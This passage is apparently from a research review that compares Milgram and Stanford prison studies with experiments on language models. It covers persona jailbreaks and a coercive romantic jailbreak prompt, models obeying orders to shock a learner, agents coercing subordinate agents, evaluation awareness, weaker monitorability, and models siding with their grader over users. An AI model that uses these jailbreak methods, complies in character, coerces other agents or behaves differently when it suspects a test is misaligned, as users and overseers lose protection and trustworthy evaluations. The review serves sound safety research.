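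Many of the questions were also harmless without the persona. One asked about the roles of men and women in society, which any model will answer. A model playing a sexist will give a sexist answer, and the study counts this as a success, but the persona changed what the question asked for rather than overcoming a refusal. The success rate without the persona was low mostly because harmless questions got harmless answers.

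For GPT-4 and Vicuna, the persona went into the system prompt, which was empty in the plain condition, so part of the effect could come from models giving system instructions higher priority. But Claude 2, which had no system prompt at the time, received the persona in the user's message and was affected most, so that priority was not essential. The lack of a neutral persona, such as a friendly librarian, is a more serious gap. Without one, the study can't show whether any role weakens a model's restraint or only a role whose views match the harmful answer.

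Roles can also make a model more careful. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas on six open models. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, giving a model the role of safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. This fits the human evidence in one respect, since the costumes in Johnson and Downing's experiment also changed behaviour in both directions.

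The length of the description mattered too. The shortest description of the safety monitor role raised refusals by 8.9 points, half the effect of the full version. This is consistent with models responding more to a role when told its purpose, as the guards in the prison studies did. However, a fuller description also contains more safety instructions, which may work without any role. In Omar and colleagues' medical tests, a one-sentence safety reminder made unsafe choices much rarer. Giving a model the same safety instructions with and without the title of safety monitor would show how much the role adds.

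Two of the models in Hu and colleagues' study refused nothing, whatever persona they were given. Both had extra training on worked solutions from a reasoning model called R1. Hu and colleagues conclude that this training contained no safety examples and erased the models' earlier ability to refuse, so the safety monitor role had nothing to strengthen. Among the other models, those with more training in following system prompts tended to respond more strongly to that role. The effect of a role therefore depends on what a model has learned about both refusing and following instructions.

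Later training can change a model's resistance to jailbreaks even when the training material is harmless. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on subjects such as mathematics and law, then tested it with five known jailbreaks, including DAN and another form of role-play. With the standard training method, DAN succeeded more often as training on mathematics went on. The evidence for a broader effect is weaker. Averaged over the five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, success rates were between about 7% and 12%, and on mathematics the standard method had the second-lowest rate of the six methods tested.

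### Training a model to refuse in any role

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, argue that a role should affect how a model speaks but not whether it refuses. For a harmful request *q* and a persona *p*, they want

P(safe reply | *p*, *q*) ≈ P(safe reply | *q*).

Their training method takes the model's replies to the plain request as a fixed target and penalises the model when a persona moves its replies away from that target. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a reply can only be a refusal or an answer, and the model refuses with probability *r* without the persona and *s* with it, the penalty is

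*r* ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*)).

In an invented example, a model refuses a request 98% of the time without a persona and 60% of the time with one. The penalty is then about 0.42. If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 95%, the penalty falls to about 0.01, and it reaches zero when the two rates are equal. Li and colleagues also train the model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones, and they include ordinary helpful answers so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. They report that the method made persona jailbreaks succeed much less often on two small open models and preserved the models' general abilities.

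The penalty alone cannot make a model safer than it is without a persona. If the model answers a harmful request asked plainly, the penalty trains it to answer just as readily in character.

The method also deals with the role the model plays, whereas the espionage group's pretext was about who was asking and why. A model has little reason to judge whether an answer is safe by the character it has been assigned. But the user's identity and purpose can matter. For example, scanning a company's network is legitimate if the company ordered the scan. Training a model to ignore all claims about identity and purpose would make it less useful to real security testers, but the model usually cannot check whether those claims are true.

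### Replies that mislead the judge

Even in a well-controlled comparison, the result depends on how the judge treats replies that are neither clear refusals nor useful answers. Franco had five models from different companies check every apparent success and counted only those that at least four judged harmful. This rule removed nearly 85% of the apparent successes for one type of attack on Opus 4.8. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of all the replies it checked, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 looked slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%), but when four were required, the order reversed (5.8% against 8.2%).

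A reply can look like a refusal and still be harmful. Franco read a small sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A judge that read only the opening lines would have counted that reply as a refusal.

Judges can also miss harmful replies. Shah and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4 itself, with human ratings of 300 replies. About 91% of the replies it marked as harmful really were, but it missed roughly a third of the harmful ones. If these error rates also applied to GPT-4's replies in character, the true share of harmful replies would be nearly 60%, not 42%.

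Other replies look like successes but are useless. In Shen and colleagues' tests, one of the swearing characters stayed in character but responded to a question about joint pain with obscenities and a suggestion to chop off the user's arms. Shen and colleagues tried to exclude such replies by counting a reply as successful only if it answered the question. Such a requirement can matter a lot, as with Nguyen and colleagues' science-fiction jailbreak, whose success depended almost entirely on the judge.

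A willing and detailed answer may also be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0% at best. An expert role gives the model no new knowledge, though it may make an answer sound more authoritative.

These problems make role-play hard to compare with Milgram's experiment, where pressing the switch was the harmful act whatever the participant was thinking. Whether a model's reply is harmful in itself depends on the request. A racist speech can do harm as soon as the model writes it, but technical instructions are dangerous only if they work. Shah and colleagues' personas had some of their highest success rates on xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where playing the character convincingly is almost the same as producing the harmful content. Those rates are weak evidence about whether a role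 can get a model to provide dangerous knowledge it would otherwise withhold.

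## Obedience and prison experiments restaged with language models

Role-play jailbreaks are hard to compare with Milgram's experiment partly because the harmful act changes with every request. Several researchers have avoided this problem by running the human experiments on models, with the shock machine or the prison described in text. The results seem much easier to compare with the human ones, but they raise Orne's old question of what the participant thinks is going on.

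### A hundred simulated participants

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) restaged the first version of Milgram's experiment with a model from OpenAI's now-obsolete GPT-3 family. The study tested how well the model could predict people's behavior, not whether the model itself would obey, so it had the model write about 100 invented participants who differed only in surname and title.

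A program wrote the record of the session up to the point where the participant, for example Mr. Lopez, had to act. The model then added a sentence about what he did next. In response to further prompts, it judged whether that sentence described a shock and whether it ended the session. If Mr. Lopez balked, the program added one of Milgram's prods.

Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). The 10-point difference is well within the margin of error. Of the 25 who stopped early, 23 did so after the 300-volt level, where the learner starts pounding on the wall, so the timing was also similar to Milgram's.

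Aher and colleagues accept that the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so they also invented a new scenario. The participant was supposedly helping to study which voices keep drivers awake, and had to submerge a driver in water whenever she drove dangerously. Again, 75 of 100 participants continued to the end. Refusals rose sharply when the driver pulled over and honked her horn, and again when she fell silent.

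No text about the new experiment existed for the model to copy this result from. But the scenario kept Milgram's schedule of punishments, the victim's protest at the twentieth step and a prod worded almost the same as his. A model trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment could have recognised the setup.

The record for Mr. Lopez also reads like fiction. At 210 volts the model mentioned the learner's screams, although the program had described none. Mr. Lopez ran out of the room at 405 volts and could still hear screaming at 420, when the learner was supposed to be silent. Milgram's learner screamed in later versions of the experiment, so the model may have been drawing on those. Aher and colleagues showed that the model could write a plausible Milgram participant, which is weak evidence about how a model responds when it receives the request itself.

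### Eleven models and twelve buttons

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) had 11 open models make the decisions themselves. Each model answered as Alice, an assistant teacher, while a program supplied fixed lines for the experimenter and Bob, the learner. Bob had to repeat pairs of words, and after each mistake the experimenter asked Alice to press the next of 12 numbered buttons.

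Bob barely noticed the first two shocks. He said "Ouch" at buttons 5 and 6, called the shocks very painful at 7 and 8, and begged to stop at 9 and 10. He no longer responded after 11. The model had to begin each reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and could then add a comment.

If the model refused, the experimenter responded with up to five prods. He first claimed that the shock would support Bob's memory, then appealed to the protocol and the success of the experiment, and ended with Milgram's statement that there was no other choice. Unlike in Milgram's script, the count carried over from one button to the next, so the sixth refusal in total ended the run, which makes it harder to reach the last button after repeated refusals.

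Pihlakas and Dagohoy also varied whether the model's comments stayed in the conversation history, whether they used Milgram's last prod or a threat to shut the model down, and whether the model made every decision or had a PRESSED inserted on every other turn as if it had written it. They ran each model 30 times in each of the eight resulting conditions. Of the 2,640 runs, 800 (30%) reached the last shock.

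In the condition closest to Milgram's, which kept the comments and had no threat or inserted presses, 65 of 330 runs (20%) reached the last shock. Three models accounted for 63 of those 65 runs. The table compares this condition with the same one without the comments. All figures come from Pihlakas and Dagohoy's results.

| Model | Runs to last shock, comments kept (of 30) | Runs to last shock, comments removed (of 30) | Average last button, comments kept | Average shocks after first refusal, comments kept |
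|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 20 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
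| All models | 65 of 330 | 105 of 330 | 7.0 | |

In this condition, the average run ended at about button 7 of 12. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock, which is true of each model's most compliant run. All 40 of Milgram's original participants went at least two-thirds of the way up his machine, and most went to the end.

They also conclude that models are subject to pressure like people, and the last column of the table is the best test of that. In Burger's replication, most participants who balked continued after the first prod. Nine of the 11 models, by contrast, gave less than one further shock on average after refusing. Gemma 3n is the clearest case, because prodding never changed what it did. In 15 runs it pressed every button without a prod, and in the other 15 it refused and kept refusing through all five prods.

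Only LFM2-24B and gpt-oss-20b often objected and then carried on, as many of Milgram's participants did. LFM2-24B typically first refused at about button 9 but still reached the last shock in 28 of 30 runs. Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models expressed distress while complying, but they have not yet counted how often.

Removing the comments raised the number of completed runs from 65 to 105, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3n account for 33 of the 40 extra runs. Refusals also became less stable. DeepSeek-V3 gave an average of 2.0 further shocks after its first refusal, up from 0.5, and Mistral Small gave 2.3, up from 0.7. A model seems more likely to act on its earlier objections when they remain in its context. This matters because developers often shorten an AI agent's history to save money or space. Pihlakas and Dagohoy sensibly recommend keeping the agent's hesitations in the shortened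 version.

The threat of shutdown had almost no overall effect. It changed the number of completed runs from 65 to 61 with the comments kept and from 105 to 110 with them removed. But the experimenter made the threat only in the fifth prod, so only a model that had already refused five times received it, and the test provides little evidence of how models respond to such threats in general. Pihlakas and Dagohoy wonder whether the threat made MiniMax-M2.5 rebel, because the model pressed fewer buttons when the threat was in place. However, half of its presses in the condition closest to Milgram's came from a single run.

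The experiment also lacks most of the changes that raised or lowered human obedience, since the experimenter never left, disagreed with a colleague or lost his authority. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) comes closer to testing such changes, although it concerns workplace norms and not harm. Eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, and attributing the norm to an executive order rather than a few people's casual remarks made no consistent difference. Milgram's participants, by contrast, mostly refused when the same orders came from an apparent fellow volunteer.

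### How the software lost some refusals

The program in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment accepted only replies in which it found PRESSED, REFUSE or a close equivalent. It deleted any other reply from the history and asked again, up to ten times per request. A model that refused in its own words could therefore "comply" on a later try with no record of having refused. Milgram could not erase a participant's memory of having just refused.

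Suppose a model refuses in 80% of its replies, but nine out of ten refusals ignore the required format, while every agreement follows it. Out of 100 replies, the program can read 20 agreements and 8 refusals. Because the program keeps asking until it gets a reply it can read, it will record a press about 70% of the time, although the model agreed in only 20% of its replies.

The problem mainly affects OpenAI's two open models. In the condition closest to Milgram's, about 38% of gpt-oss-120b's replies and 40% of gpt-oss-20b's were unusable, compared with almost none of Gemma 3n's. The 20 completed runs by gpt-oss-20b may therefore overstate its willingness to press. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the unusable replies were refusals, but acknowledge that this still needs checking.

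The program could also make the opposite mistake. If a reply did not begin with an expected word, the program looked for "pressed" anywhere in the text before it looked for "refuse", so a reply stating that nobody should have pressed the button would count as a press.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy ended a run after ten unusable replies in a row and counted it as a refusal, so the errors did not all favour compliance. But software that retries until it gets a usable answer still selects for agreement if a model's replies are usable more often when it agrees than when it refuses. The same could happen in any automated system that gives an agent a fixed menu of actions, even without an authority figure.

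### Pattern continuation

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that language models may keep pressing because they continue patterns. After nine turns that begin with PRESSED, the most likely start to the tenth is another PRESSED, whatever has happened to Bob. They hypothesize that this tendency works on the words themselves and can override the model's processing of what the situation means. They compare it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values, which may lead someone to continue in order to justify what he has already done. But a model could continue a pattern without feeling discomfort or having anything to justify.

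Two of the results fit the hypothesis. More runs reached the end when the comments were removed, which left only a column of identical words. Inserting presses, which lengthens the pattern, raised the number of completed runs across all conditions from 341 to 459 out of 1,320.

Both results have other explanations, though. The comments broke up the pattern, but they also contained the model's reasons for objecting, so removing them removed an argument for stopping. When the program inserted every other press, the model made only six decisions instead of 12. A model with a fixed chance of refusing at each decision would reach the end more often even if its earlier presses had no effect on its decisions.

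The timing of refusals also counts against a very strong version of the hypothesis. DeepSeek-V3 first refused at about button 8 on average and Qwen2.5-7B at about button 9, around the time Bob called the shocks very painful. If every repetition made the pattern harder to break, models should mostly have refused early or not at all. Bob's pain seems to have outweighed a long run of presses, though the pattern could still have delayed the refusals.

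Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose hiding the model's past actions from it, which should reduce compliance if they are right. That would also hide how far the shocks had escalated, so a second version should keep all the events but describe each press in different words. If the exact repetition matters, this change alone should make the model refuse earlier. If compliance stays the same, the model is more likely to be responding to having already agreed, which is closer to the commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues found.

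### Asking a model to imagine that it is human

In the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes a restaging with much higher obedience. He and his colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model Kimi as agents. They told the agents that a real student was in the next room, and did not tell them that the experiment was a simulation. The agents went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs.

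Some models refused, saying they were AI systems. Ben-Zion told CTech that the researchers then told the model to imagine it was human, without telling it what to decide. But this instruction is a persona prompt, and only models that had refused received it. The 79% therefore reflects an authority's orders combined, in some runs, with a role that removed the model's stated reason for refusing. Ben-Zion did not say how many runs included this prompt.

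The role may also have changed what the model was trying to do. A model that imagines being a human participant in a memory study with a shock machine might press the switch to imitate the well-known finding that most people did.

Kimi's results suggest that the set-up matters. Kimi K2.5 never reached the last shock in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's 240 runs. If Ben-Zion's team divided its 80 runs equally among four models, the other three could have completed at most 60 of the roughly 63 completed runs, so Kimi must have completed at least about three. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi, but the instruction to imagine being human is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

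Ben-Zion puts most weight on the moral ratings the agents gave afterwards. They rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15, and he concludes that they understood that their actions were wrong and obeyed anyway. But the models could have ranked the acts without believing that a student was being hurt when they pressed the switch, just as readers can rank the crimes in a novel. If they didn't believe it, the gap between their judgment and their actions is much less alarming.

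### Guards and prisoners

In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), pairs of AI agents played a prison guard and a prisoner. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape, and the guard always aimed to keep order and control. The instructions described the guard as abusive or respectful, or left out his personality, and described the prisoner as rebellious or peaceful, or left out his. Five open models, now old, produced 2,000 conversations of up to 19 messages each.

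Two of the five models usually failed to stay in their roles, for example by speaking for the other agent, so Campedelli and colleagues excluded them. The other three models produced 993 usable conversations. Automatic classifiers scored every message for toxicity, harassment and violence.

The guard's personality had the largest effect. An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points compared with a guard whose prompt specified no personality, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by about 10. A peaceful prisoner also raised the guard's toxicity, by about 7 points, which Campedelli and colleagues take as a sign that submission may encourage abuse.

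Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a described personality. Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles is enough to produce abuse. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo drew the same conclusion about their guards, and it has the same weakness here. The "blank" guard still had the goal of keeping control, and the prisoner was still trying to get something from him. The experiment had no comparison in which two agents discussed a similar request without being a guard and a prisoner, so it can't show how much the roles added.

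*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* put one AI agent in charge of another's work and varied whether they were manager and subordinate or equals. The manager role produced high levels of coercion in every non-Anthropic model, while Anthropic's models never escalated to threats. But the role also made models more likely to recognise that they were in a test, so some of the coercion could have been a performance.

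Campedelli and colleagues tested that possibility directly. In half of the conversations, they told both agents that the exchange was part of research inspired by the Stanford prison study. Independently of that, they warned half of the pairs that the conversation might contain abusive language. Both messages are strong demand characteristics, meaning cues about the behavior a study expects, but neither had more than a minor effect on toxicity.

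This could mean that the agents did not act on what the researchers seemed to expect, just as people did not in several large survey experiments. But the words "guard" and "prisoner" may already have been enough for the models to recognise the situation, so the extra hints added no information. Repeating the test with unfamiliar roles, such as a harbour master and a ship's captain, would help separate these explanations.

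The conversations developed differently from events at Stanford, where harassment grew over several days. Zimbardo attributes much of it to the prisoners' rebellion. Among the agents, toxicity usually stayed level or peaked in the first few messages and then fell. One agent's toxicity did not reliably predict the other's in the next message, although a conversation of 19 messages is too short for that test to detect much. The model seems to have adopted a tone for its character at the start and kept it, whereas the Stanford guards changed as events unfolded. This is a mismatch between the two cases rather than a failure of the study, since Campedelli and colleagues say that they did not set out to reproduce human behaviour.

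*CoBRA* (2025) turns the two experiments into a scale for measuring a model's bias towards authority. It contains 75 variations on Milgram's situation and 30 on the prison study. In the prison variations, the model has power over a group and chooses between options such as enforcing strict compliance and working out a joint solution. Each answer scores from 0 (weakest bias) to 4 (strongest). Averaging over many variations makes the result depend less on the wording of any one. But the model only picks from described options, so the score measures its answers to a questionnaire.

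### What the model may take the experiment to be

A model's compliance in a restaged Milgram experiment may depend on whether it recognises the famous study or a safety test. If it recognises the study and writes the part of a participant, it would usually obey, because most participants in the best-known version did. If it recognises a safety test, it would probably refuse, because its post-training rewarded refusing harmful requests. A compliance rate of 20% or 79% could come from any mixture of these two responses, with or without some effect of the authority itself.

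Pihlakas and Dagohoy describe the shocks as ones that the models thought were or could have been real, but they did not measure this belief. When a model writes PRESSED, a word appears in a file and nobody is shocked, so a model that treats the scene as fiction is correct, much like Orne and Holland's trusting participants. The virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment showed that people may still refuse when they know the victim is not real, but complying with that knowledge is poor evidence of a willingness to cause harm. The restaged experiments are therefore a less direct test of that willingness than jailbreaks, because a model's answer to a jailbreak can do damage even if the model treats the conversation as fiction.

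Researchers can avoid some of these problems by adapting the human experiment to models instead of copying it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) replaced the line-length comparisons in Asch's conformity study with sentences that had a missing word. Each of six recent models first filled the gap 100 times on its own to show which words it preferred. It then chose from four words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked the same one.

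The conformity shift is the change in the share of trials in which a model picks a word after others have picked it, compared with when it chooses alone. With ten others, the shift averaged 49 percentage points when the model often used the word itself, 30 points when the word was new but close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero when its meaning was far from the favourite's. The models almost never agreed with a group that was plainly wrong, although Asch's participants sometimes did.

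The models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study seem to have used other people's answers to settle close choices. The researchers do not claim that the models felt social pressure. Bose, by contrast, got high conformity from a model by naming Asch's experiment in the prompt. This difference suggests that a recognisable copy of a famous study can produce behaviour that an adapted version does not.

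### Evaluation awareness and pleasing the grader

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It is the closest counterpart to a participant knowing he is in an experiment, and it has become a practical problem for developers. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits how far its alignment test results generalise.

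A critical review, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, gives this awareness as one reason to doubt that good test results show good behaviour elsewhere. The doubt is justified, but it applies to bad results too. A model that presses a shock button because it has recognised a famous experiment may behave better in other settings.

Searching a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer watching the model is less able to detect problems. The absence of such remarks is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model did not suspect a test.

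Orne's participants not only recognised that they were being tested but also wanted to give the researcher a useful result. Models may acquire a similar motive from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their replies. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

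A model with this tendency resembles Orne's good subject because it acts on what it believes the person judging it wants. But Orne thought people helped out of respect for science, while the model's tendency comes from training that reinforces whatever earns a high score. The result comes from one training run that lacked the usual safety training, so it is uncertain how strong the tendency is in released models.

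In a restaged Milgram experiment, a model trying to please the grader would press the shock button if it thought the grader rewarded following instructions and using the required format, but would refuse if it thought the grader was checking for safety.

### A simulating control for models

Orne's simulating control, in which some participants only pretend to be hypnotised, can be adapted to find out whether cues alone could produce a model's behaviour. The experiment should use a task that doesn't resemble Milgram's. For example, an agent could manage a building's heating through software tools while a supervisor orders steps that would increasingly endanger a tenant. The agent would run in four groups:

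1. The ordinary group receives the task and the supervisor's orders, with no mention of a test.
2. The pretending group also learns in advance that the building is simulated and nobody can get hurt. Its instructions are to act as an agent would if it believed that everything was real.
3. The informed group learns that the building is simulated, but nobody asks it to pretend.
4. The predicting group reads a description of the whole procedure, guesses its purpose and forecasts what an agent would do.

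A program without access to the group labels should give the orders and score the actions. Researchers can put the same model in every group because no memory carries over between runs, whereas Orne had to use people who resisted hypnosis as the subjects who pretended to be hypnotized.

Each group should also face at least one moderating factor, such as an engineer who objects to the supervisor's orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection lowers the share of runs in which the model completes the dangerous steps from 30% to 10% in the ordinary group, but only from 65% to 60% in the pretending group. With 400 runs for each percentage, the 15-point difference between these drops would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The model's ordinary behaviour would then be more than acting out its prediction of what an agent would do.

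If the two groups behaved alike, the cues alone could explain the result. But as in Orne's studies, this would not prove that the ordinary group was pretending.

The informed group is necessary because an instruction to pretend is itself a persona prompt, which may weaken refusals. Comparing the informed and ordinary groups shows whether the danger being real affects how often the model complies. If both groups comply equally often, either the model does not factor in the danger or the ordinary group was already treating the building as simulated. The model's actions alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which differ in what the model represents internally.

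## Why an assigned role changes a model's answers: theories and internal measurements

A model that gives a harmful answer in character may be going against its own assessment of the request, or it may be writing what the character would write. The transcript looks the same in either case. Researchers have proposed several theories of how a role affects a model and have begun to test them by measuring and altering the network's activity as it answers.

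### Roles as simulated characters

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating a language model as an actor that is always playing some part. Ackles and Whitson (2026) explain in *Blind Compliance* that many characters fit the text at the start of a conversation, and each new message narrows the range. Shanahan's account contradicts the claim, common among people who share role-play jailbreaks, that the prompt frees a true self the developer has locked away. On his account there is no such self, and the prompt only gives the model a different part. Its answers should then suit the part, so a cautious character should refuse more often than the default assistant and a reckless one less often. Hu and colleagues found that a safety-monitor persona raised refusals, which fits this prediction.

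The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues also predicts that training an assistant on a reply will make it more like the sort of person who would give that reply to that prompt. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models that learned to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people, perhaps because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The wider change disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. This fits the theory, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of a person's character.

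Researchers proposed many of these explanations after seeing the results. If training on insecure code had left the models otherwise harmless, the theory could have explained that too, since careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do. Predictions about what happens inside the network are a stricter test. If the theory is right, a successful persona prompt should move the network's activity away from its usual pattern for the assistant and towards the pattern for another character.

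Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is because they don't know where a model's goals come from. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where all goals belong to the characters, to a network that has its own goals and plays the assistant only to achieve them. The network might also have learned a simple way of switching between characters that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. They think the evidence does little to settle the question, and that more post-training could make their account less accurate.

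One of their own experiments shows the difficulty. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model wrote the outcome that selected the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The assistant's preferences therefore seem to have affected what the model wrote as the user.

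### Competing goals and coercive control

Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023, which Ackles and Whitson also summarise. Training teaches a chat model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes these goals conflict. When a user tells the model to play DAN, it must either obey or refuse. On this account, the character matters mainly as an instruction to follow. Firm demands about the task and the form of the answer should therefore weaken refusals even without a character, and adding a description of a character should have little further effect.

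Ackles and Whitson propose that some persona jailbreaks work through coercive control. They closely read one jailbreak, popular among users of Claude, that gives the model a character in love with the user and treats refusal as a betrayal of the relationship. They use the sociologist Evan Stark's account of abusive relationships to match parts of the prompt to a controlling partner's tactics, such as imposing an identity or delivering rules with declarations of love. They argue that training on human ratings makes models seek approval, which leaves them vulnerable to a user who makes approval depend on obedience. Their argument does not depend on the model having experiences.

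Kaposi and Sumeghy apply the same concept to Milgram's experimenter, but they attribute his control to what he left unsaid, whereas the jailbreak's demands are explicit and lengthy.

If Ackles and Whitson are right, the same instructions should work better with the romantic relationship than without it. They did not test this, and the simulation theory would also predict compliance, because a character who would do anything for the user is a character who complies. They note that the jailbreak's creator based the version for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on a forged policy instead. This is closer to an authority cue, and it suggests that the relationship was not essential. Their statement that efforts to protect models from persona jailbreaks have had minimal success is out of date, since Franco's fixed role-play templates rarely worked on recent Claude models.

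Researchers have also suggested that some jailbreaks work because the model misidentifies who is speaking, and so gives a user's words as much weight as its operator's instructions or its own thoughts.

### Activation directions and steering

Each layer of a network represents every piece of the text it processes as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. An activation direction is a direction in the space of possible activations that corresponds to a trait or behaviour. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations in each of two contrasting conditions and subtracting one average from the other.

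Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) when the model answered as the assistant and (1, −1) when it played other characters. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). We can find how far a new activation *h* = (2, 1) lies along *v* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The assistant's average scores 4.8 on this measure and the other characters' average scores −0.2, so *h* lies between them.

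Steering changes *h* while the model runs:

| Change | Calculation | New activation | Score along *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction with strength 2 | *h* + 2*v* | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| Remove the direction | *h* − 2*v* | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Keep the score from falling below 3 | *h* + *v* | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |

If a score rises and falls with a behaviour, the two are correlated, but this doesn't show that the direction influences the behaviour. If steering changes the behaviour, the direction can influence it, though steering may also push the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Researchers measure how closely two directions agree by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the score on the other.

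Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights they can download, so the measurements below come from open models. Many of these models are small, and none is among the strongest now available.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they wrote five prompts and asked the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They then averaged the activations from the replies in which the model had taken on the role.

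The roles differed most along a single line, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. The order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

When steered along this axis, base models, which have had no post-training, more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. This supports the claim by Marks and colleagues that developers build the assistant from characters the network had already learned.

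Lu and colleagues then tested the models on 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, but to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant made harmful answers much rarer, usually without producing a refusal. In one example, Llama recommended vandalism when playing an environmental extremist, but suggested a boycott in answer to the same question when steered. Steering seems to have removed the extremist's outlook rather than restored an objection that the role had suppressed.

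Steering every reply could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, the last operation in the table above. It changes an activation only when its score along the axis falls below a set minimum. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut would lower a harmful-answer rate of 65.3% to about 26%, and a rate of 88.5% to about 35%, which are still far above the rates without a persona. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the effect may be smaller on new prompts.

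Distance from the assistant does not predict harm well by itself. In another experiment, the model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The first reply's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end of the axis rarely led to harmful ones. Leaving the default character therefore seems to make harm possible, and the new character seems to largely determine whether it happens.

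The content of the user's latest message also explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and drifted away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In these measurements, a persona is more like a response to the latest cue than a role that a person gradually grows into. But the user's messages build on the earlier conversation, and the commitment effect shows that a model's previous answers can affect whether it complies.

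### Steering a model towards compliance

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how a compliant persona affects refusal. They found a "compliant" direction by comparing the model's activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. They added this direction at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered 313 harmful prompts. In some conditions, they also removed the same direction, or a random one, at a particular layer.

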